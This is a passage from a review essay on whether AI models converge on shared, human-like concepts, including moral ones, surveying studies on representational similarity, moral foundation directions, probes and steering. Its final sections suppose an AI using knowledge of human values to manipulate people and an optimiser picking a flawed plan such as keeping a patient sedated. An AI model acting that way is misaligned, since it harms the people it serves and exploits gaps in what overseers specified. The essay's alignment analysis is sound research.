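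The argument about interpretability is stronger, because a representation that works in another model must have a fairly stable form. But Cheng and colleagues knew where to look for the representation of France because the word was in the prompt. An engineer looking for the representation of a patient's health in a hospital's AI while the AI was planning would have no such word to guide the search.

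### More tasks, larger models and simpler solutions

Huh and colleagues propose three explanations for convergence. The first is that each added task leaves fewer representations that work for every task. Many representations can separate cats from dogs, but fewer can also support judging distances, reading signs and naming breeds. The second is that larger networks are more likely to get close to the best representation, if there is one. The third is that deep networks' tendency to find simple solutions grows with size, which would stop large networks from using their extra capacity to become complicated in different ways.

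These explanations do not by themselves show that the structure of the world causes the agreement. Developers choose the tasks, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like performance and favour designs that suit the available hardware. They also accept that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge, because a shortcut may work better for that purpose than a good model of reality.

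They also propose an endpoint. Imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which determines one photograph and one sentence that belong to no other event. A contrastive learner trains by distinguishing observations that occurred close together in time from observations paired at random. Huh and colleagues show that its ideal representation gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product, a measure of similarity, equals their pointwise mutual information plus a constant:

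PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))].

Suppose umbrellas are present at 10% of moments and rain at 20%. If they were unrelated, they would coincide 2% of the time. If they coincide 8% of the time instead, their mutual information is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.39. If sunshine is present half the time but coincides with umbrellas only 1% of the time, the figure is ln(0.01/0.05), or about −1.61. The learner will therefore represent umbrellas as similar to rain and dissimilar to sunshine. In this world, photographs and sentences coincide as often as the events behind them, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities.

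Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs. The resulting layout roughly matched that of language models' representations of colour words, and both resembled human colour perception. The derivation holds strictly only if every observation contains all the information about its event, and real captions leave some out. It also applies to contrastive learners, whereas large language models train mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word).

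### A statistic of the data

The philosophical critique *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts the evidence that models converge but rejects the conclusion that an ideal reality lies behind the data. Pointwise mutual information is a statistic of the process that generates the data, and the mathematics doesn't require such a reality. Drawing on Wittgenstein, the critique treats categories as useful compressions whose members resemble one another in overlapping ways. Within physical limits, human practice determines which words go with which scenes, and that practice changes over time.

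Suppose the umbrella example used a collection of holiday photographs in which 80% are sunny, 10% show an umbrella and 9% show both. The mutual information between umbrellas and sunshine would then be ln(0.09/0.08), or about 0.12, instead of −1.61. The physics of rain is the same, but people chose which moments to photograph. If agreement between models comes largely from such choices, it is the fragile kind that the Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis describes, and it might not extend to an AI that gathers its own data.

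*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. It suggests studying how systems use their representations in tasks. The experiments in *Plato's Key* partly do this. Shuffled rotations almost never worked, so chance correlation cannot explain the result. But the swap would work equally well whether the key for "France" reflected the country itself or only the way people write about it.

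### What training treats as the same thing

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a convergence theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that its designers treat as two views of the same thing. Training brings the network's vectors for the two inputs closer together, while another term in the training loss keeps the vectors spread out so that the network cannot give every input the same vector.

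Suppose one JEPA sees only images and another only text. Let z be a state of the world, g the process that turns it into an image or a text, and f the trained network. The theorem states that

f(g(z)) = Q · h(z),

where h is a single representation common to both networks and Q is a rotation that may differ between them. The proof is short. If images and texts are just two notations for the same states, the networks face the same training problem in different notations, so they have the same best solutions. The theorem requires four conditions:

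- The world has a finite number of states, and each image or text identifies exactly one of them.
- The positive pairs connect the same states, equally often, in images and in text.
- Training reaches the best possible solution for the whole distribution of data.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation, which Balestriero and LeCun prove for a simpler training objective than the one in their experiments.

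The result depends mostly on the condition on pairs. Two people's captions of the same photograph share the scene but not the wording. Two fragments of a single caption share both, so a network that learns from such fragments devotes part of its representation to wording, and no image model can match that part. A second theorem limits how far two networks can differ when their pairs differ.

Balestriero and LeCun also show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA that pairs the beginning of a text with its continuation. The two parts come from the same document, so they share the author's wording and style. This suggests that language models should agree only partly with vision models. Balestriero and LeCun tested this prediction by training the same 109-million-parameter network in both ways.

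On the Wikipedia items that Huh and colleagues used, the JEPA that learned from different descriptions of the same image reached a neighbour score of 0.109 with the vision model DINOv2 after 21.6 million samples. A model trained on the same texts to predict the next token took 900 million samples, 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger. In a smaller experiment, giving the next-token model pairs of captions barely raised its score, from 0.042 to 0.043, while the JEPA scored 0.062.

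The method requires texts to be grouped by the image they describe. An AI captioner that had seen the image wrote two of the three texts for each web image. In a smaller run that replaced these two with a paraphrase of the original text, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. Information about the images therefore entered through the texts and their grouping, so the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is weaker evidence than the comparison between training methods, and 0.184 is still a low score.

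According to the theorem, whether learners agree depends on what each one treats as the same thing. An experiment with video clips supports this. DINOv2, which learns from different crops of one photograph, agreed more with an image model trained on crops than with one trained on different frames of a clip. Some of these pairings can come from the world, since consecutive frames usually show the same scene regardless of who is watching. Others come from people, and the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement from a mind that groups its experience differently.

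### Models of matter

If models agree only because they learn from the same human photographs and prose, models that learn from neither should not agree. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take a string of symbols representing a molecule as input. Others are trained on data from quantum-mechanical simulations to predict energies and forces from the positions of a molecule's atoms.

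Models that read small molecules as strings and models that read their atomic positions had similar representations. On a hybrid of CKA and the neighbour score, some pairs agreed more than any vision and language models in the 2024 study. Agreement between protein models that read sequences and those that read structures was nearly twice as strong as for the best small-molecule pairs. The small molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings contained most of the information in the atomic positions. This nearly meets the condition in Huh and colleagues' derivation that both kinds of observation carry the same information.

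Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately were also more similar to the best model. Shared training data may explain part of this trend, since the best model trained on the same collection of materials as many of the others. But the trend also appeared within families of models as the models got larger, which is harder to explain by shared data.

The strong form of the objection therefore fails, because human photographs and captions cannot explain agreement between a model of molecular strings and a model of atomic positions. A weaker version survives, because on familiar materials, models of different designs trained on the same data agreed more than models of the same design trained on different data. The model MACE-OFF predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation was quite unlike those of the other strong models, so good performance did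 not require the common representation.

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested materials models on large, complex molecules unlike those in most of their training data. Nearly all the models predicted energies poorly, yet their overall arrangements of the molecules were more alike than their arrangements of familiar materials. The models agreed because they had failed in similar ways. Their representations lacked information needed to describe the molecules, and the models now grouped by network design rather than training data.

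## Whether the shared concepts are human ones, and whether values are among them

Models can agree with one another while all of them differ from people. The materials models that failed in similar ways on unfamiliar molecules are one example. To find out whether shared concepts are human concepts, researchers have to compare models with people directly.

### What vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and looked for parts that recur. Each model processed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, the researchers built a table S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs. They then looked for a table W, with 50 columns and no negative entries, such that

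S ≈ W · Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a dimension that gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, another to food and another to anything with a rough texture. Two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.

To measure how universal a dimension is, Mahner and colleagues matched each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality score is its average squared cosine similarity to its 161 matches, calibrated against shuffled photographs. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model gives a match of about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur only imperfectly across models.

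The researchers then showed people the photographs with the highest weights on 1,059 of the dimensions. People found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by kind of object or by meaning, sometimes together with appearance. Networks therefore tend to share the dimensions that people can recognise. The model-specific dimensions still account for as much of each model's similarity table as the universal ones do, so they are not just noise.

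Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (a correlation of 0.76 across models). They were also better at predicting activity in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects (0.74). Guessing would predict 33% of human choices. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% and the other half 37%, a small but consistent difference.

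Mahner and colleagues found no single design choice that explains universality. Among 64 models trained on the same classification task, the type of architecture had no significant effect. Neither did a larger training set, and universality was unrelated to a model's size or accuracy. They suggest that the dimensions reflect the visual world itself. But some of the comparisons were too small to rule out a real effect. The test of training-set size, for example, compared six models with six others.

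Breadth of training did seem to matter. Networks each trained on one narrow visual task, such as removing noise from pictures, had average scores of 0.05–0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects. These results fit Huh and colleagues' explanation that each added task leaves fewer workable representations. The lack of any relation with model size fits their hypothesis less well, because they expected larger models to converge more.

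People influenced the result by building the models for tasks they find useful and by choosing photographs of everyday objects. The study could not remove either influence.

### Where models and people differ

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, ran the odd-one-out task on two AI models and compared the results with 4.7 million human choices. They gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 the photographs. They then derived 66 dimensions from each set of choices to predict which objects a person or model treats as similar. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated strongly with a human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, but neither had the human dimensions for red, white and black, even though Gemini's input included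 the colours. Both models are now several generations old.

Du and colleagues also found that a model's answers can be more human-like than its representations. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, similarities derived from its answers correlated at 0.70 with human similarities, but those calculated from its internal vectors correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the two correlations were almost equal. An engineer who wants to pick out a concept inside a model needs its internal representation, so human-like answers can give too favourable an impression of how human-like that representation is.

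The mismatch is sharper within categories. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 language models on 1,049 items that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s. They grouped each model's vectors into clusters and scored how well these matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a small model by current standards, reached 0.60, so size was not decisive.

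People also consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by how close their vectors were to the vector for the category's name, such as "bird". For most models, the correlation with human rankings was below 0.2. This test is crude, because a model could store typicality in another form. But if the result holds up, these models capture roughly where the human categories lie and much less about which members are typical.

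The results are different for vision models. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) gave people and models three kinds of odd-one-out questions. Guessing would again be right a third of the time.

| Images compared | Models before fine-tuning | Agreement among people | Models after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
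| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 82–94% (classifiers and image–text models) | 89% | Up to 93% |

The models drew category boundaries about as well as people did, but some hardly beat chance on the broad distinctions. One classifier placed lizards close to plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. These results seem to conflict with Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share a coarse layout. However, they used DINOv2, which scored best on the broad distinctions and came within five points of the agreement among people.

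To correct the mismatch, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a simple transformation of one large model's vectors to human judgments, then used the transformed model to teach the others. The transformation could only stretch, rotate and shift the vectors, so the large model probably already had most of the information, though human judgments were still needed to find the human arrangement of it. The retrained models also became more like one another, and Mahner and colleagues found that eight of nine models treated this way increased in universality. This may be because models naturally converge on human concepts, or only because the retrained models all learned from the same model.

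Comparisons with the human brain mostly support convergence on human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned from text alone predict people's judgments and match patterns of brain activity. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages* (2025) finds common structure across languages, and suggests that people and models both pick up features of life that vary little between cultures. For example, many cultures have similar families, and so a similar concept of "parent". This explanation supports convergence on human concepts, but it relies on features of human life as much as on the physical world.

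### From objects to values

Wentworth distinguishes human values from their inputs, the things people care about. In a later comment, which still predates all these experiments, he explained that his 2020 estimate of about 70% was the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. By then he put that chance at 85% or more. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and said the main kind of argument against it was how widely values differ between distant cultures.

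In the hospital example, the inputs include the patient's pain, how long they will live and their chance of going home. The patient's values determine whether an extra year is worth a month of painful treatment. Two relatives could agree about every input and still disagree about the treatment. An AI with accurate concepts of pain and survival would therefore understand those inputs but not know how to weigh them.

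Yudkowsky's claim that values are heavily reflective also casts doubt on some of the inputs. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one participant noted that many of the things people want are states of their own minds, such as happiness or freedom from pain. People also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot built to minimise the amount of blue in the world would have a goal that barely refers to the robot.

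But a concept that is reflective for a person need not be reflective for an AI, because people are part of the AI's environment. Another participant argued that people could learn to predict what an alien species values without using their own self-reflection. An AI might learn about humans in the same way. This could be harder for the AI, though, because it may have to build its model of a human mind from scratch, whereas a person can use their own mind as a model of another's. It is an empirical question whether that model would be compact enough to pick out.

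*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?*, a forum post, takes the argument that predicting people requires modelling their values and applies it to language models. It suggests that "betrayal", "autonomy" and "fairness" would be as useful for predicting internet text as "tree" is for predicting forests, and that it is hard to think of a simpler set of concepts that would work. The post concedes that fairness has no precise definition, but argues that a model would probably learn it about as vaguely as people do.

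This is a persuasive argument that such models learn everyday moral concepts. It is less clear which version of a person's values they would learn, because what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. One commenter on Wentworth's post expected a good predictor to represent both. It might also represent what people would value if they were more consistent, just as someone predicting students' mistakes benefits from knowing the right answer. A critic replied that people's behaviour doesn't form a coherent system that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances, and neither do their ideals. If the critic is right, there may be no single concept of a person's values for an AI to find.

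### Experiments on moral concepts

Few experiments have tested value concepts inside models, and most compare each model with human labels rather than with other models. Many of these experiments use moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgment by a handful of basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, a study of 14 models from four families. For each moral foundation, such as care or fairness, they computed a direction by averaging a model's hidden states over short moral scenarios about that foundation and subtracting the average for other scenarios. When they measured how far Reddit posts lay along each direction, the directions separated the posts in line with the labels people had given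 them, even in models given only predictive training. Adding a direction to a model's hidden states also shifted its moral judgments predictably.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 23 models. They averaged each model's vectors for the most typical examples of care and did the same for harm. If a model represents the two as opposites, the cosine similarity between the averages should be negative. It was positive in 18 of the 23 models, and for authority and subversion it was positive in 21. All 23 models represented sanctity and degradation as opposites. People also see some actions as more typical of a category than others, such as a killing as a clearer case of harm than a slap. The models captured these differences only modestly, with an average correlation of 0.37 even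 at the best layer.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Yu and colleagues asked whether a model separates one moral subject from another, whereas Li and colleagues asked whether it separates good from bad within a subject. The vectors for care and harm may be close because both concern suffering. A model could still tell them apart, since two vectors can be fairly close and still differ in a consistent direction. Each human label in the second study also came from only one annotator, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Even so, a model that represents care and harm similarly gives an engineer a less convenient target than one that represents them as opposite ends of a scale.

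*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found directions for six moral foundations in three OLMo models. The directions were distinct but related, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Moral psychologists divide the foundations into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together, but the models showed no sign of this grouping. The test was too weak to settle the matter, because six foundations can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, too few for any result to reach the usual threshold for significance.

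Reblitz-Richardson also studied dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The models' directions for dilemmas came partly from the directions for the two conflicting foundations, but most of each direction was specific to the conflict. This is evidence about the inputs to a decision, but it doesn't show how a model weighs them or whether it weighs them as people would.

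A model's moral judgments can match human ones even if it doesn't keep its concepts of value separate. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), Cho, Li and Leshinskaya asked people and models to rate sentences for morality and for grammar. The sentences described 17 actions, each in four versions with progressively more grammatical errors. People's moral and grammar ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but in several open models the correlation was 0.33–0.46. Qwen2.5 7B rated a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10. The same model's moral ratings had a 0.97 correlation with people's.

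Immorality lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar hardly affected the moral ones. Closed models mostly did not confuse grammar with morality, although some confused morality with price. If a hospital's AI made a similar mistake about prognosis, a variable that seemed to track how well a patient was doing might also rise with how admirable the patient was, and nobody would notice from the AI's moral judgments alone.

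The most direct test of whether models share moral concepts had a negative result. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's hidden states, to estimate which ethical frameworks a model was using as it reasoned. When the researchers moved a probe from Llama to Qwen or back, it performed 32.5–47.6% worse than a probe trained on the receiving model, and no better than always predicting that model's average. However, they apparently didn't fit a rotation between the models first, which Cheng and colleagues did for facts. Two models with identical concepts could fail a test without this step, because models usually encode the same concept differently in their hidden states. Repeating the test with a fitted rotation would give much better evidence on whether moral concepts are shared.

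Cultural variation, which worried Wentworth, also appears in the data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' decisions on moral dilemmas in several languages with the values of those languages' speakers, and found sparse and inconsistent relationships. Models may share moral concepts and still fail to represent how a particular community uses them.

### From a concept to a goal

Getting an AI to pursue a human concept has four requirements. The network must contain the concept, engineers must find it, they must make it the system's goal, and it must still match the human concept when the system searches hard for ways to achieve that goal. Similarity scores address only the first requirement, and mainly for familiar cases. Probes, steering and translation between models help with the second. None of these methods shows that a system is pursuing the concept or that the match would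 survive such a search.

A model can represent a value without pursuing it. A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* compared a model to an actor who plays a serial killer without wanting to kill. A system that predicts people must represent the values of both thieves and their victims, and it can't have all of these as its own goals. It could also use its knowledge of what people value to manipulate them.

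Human-like answers don't show what a system is pursuing either. Li and colleagues trained four models to prefer the moral judgments that people had made. The models soon gave the right judgment 69–78% of the time, but the RSA score between their representations and the human judgments stayed at about 0.05. Training had changed the models' answers about morality but left their moral concepts arranged much as before. The steering work of Yu and colleagues shows that a concept can influence a model's output. But the researchers applied the steering themselves, which falls well short of retargeting a system's own search so that it plans to achieve the concept.

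The last step is the hardest to test, because optimising for a concept tends to select the cases where it fails. Suppose an AI's variable for health combines good organ function with low distress. In ordinary patients, this matches what a doctor means by health. But a plan that keeps a patient permanently sedated, with every organ working perfectly, might score higher than one that makes the patient healthy. If one plan in 100,000 has this kind of flaw, a test on 1,000 randomly chosen plans has about a 1% chance of including one. An AI that searches a million plans will find about ten, and it will choose one of them if they have the highest scores.

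After Muttenthaler and colleagues brought vision models closer to human judgments, the models became up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. A more human-like representation can thus be more robust. But the set of photographs was fixed, whereas a capable optimiser could keep searching until it found a case where the concept fails. A similarity score averages over the items the researchers chose, so a gap that affects one case in 100,000 would barely change it.
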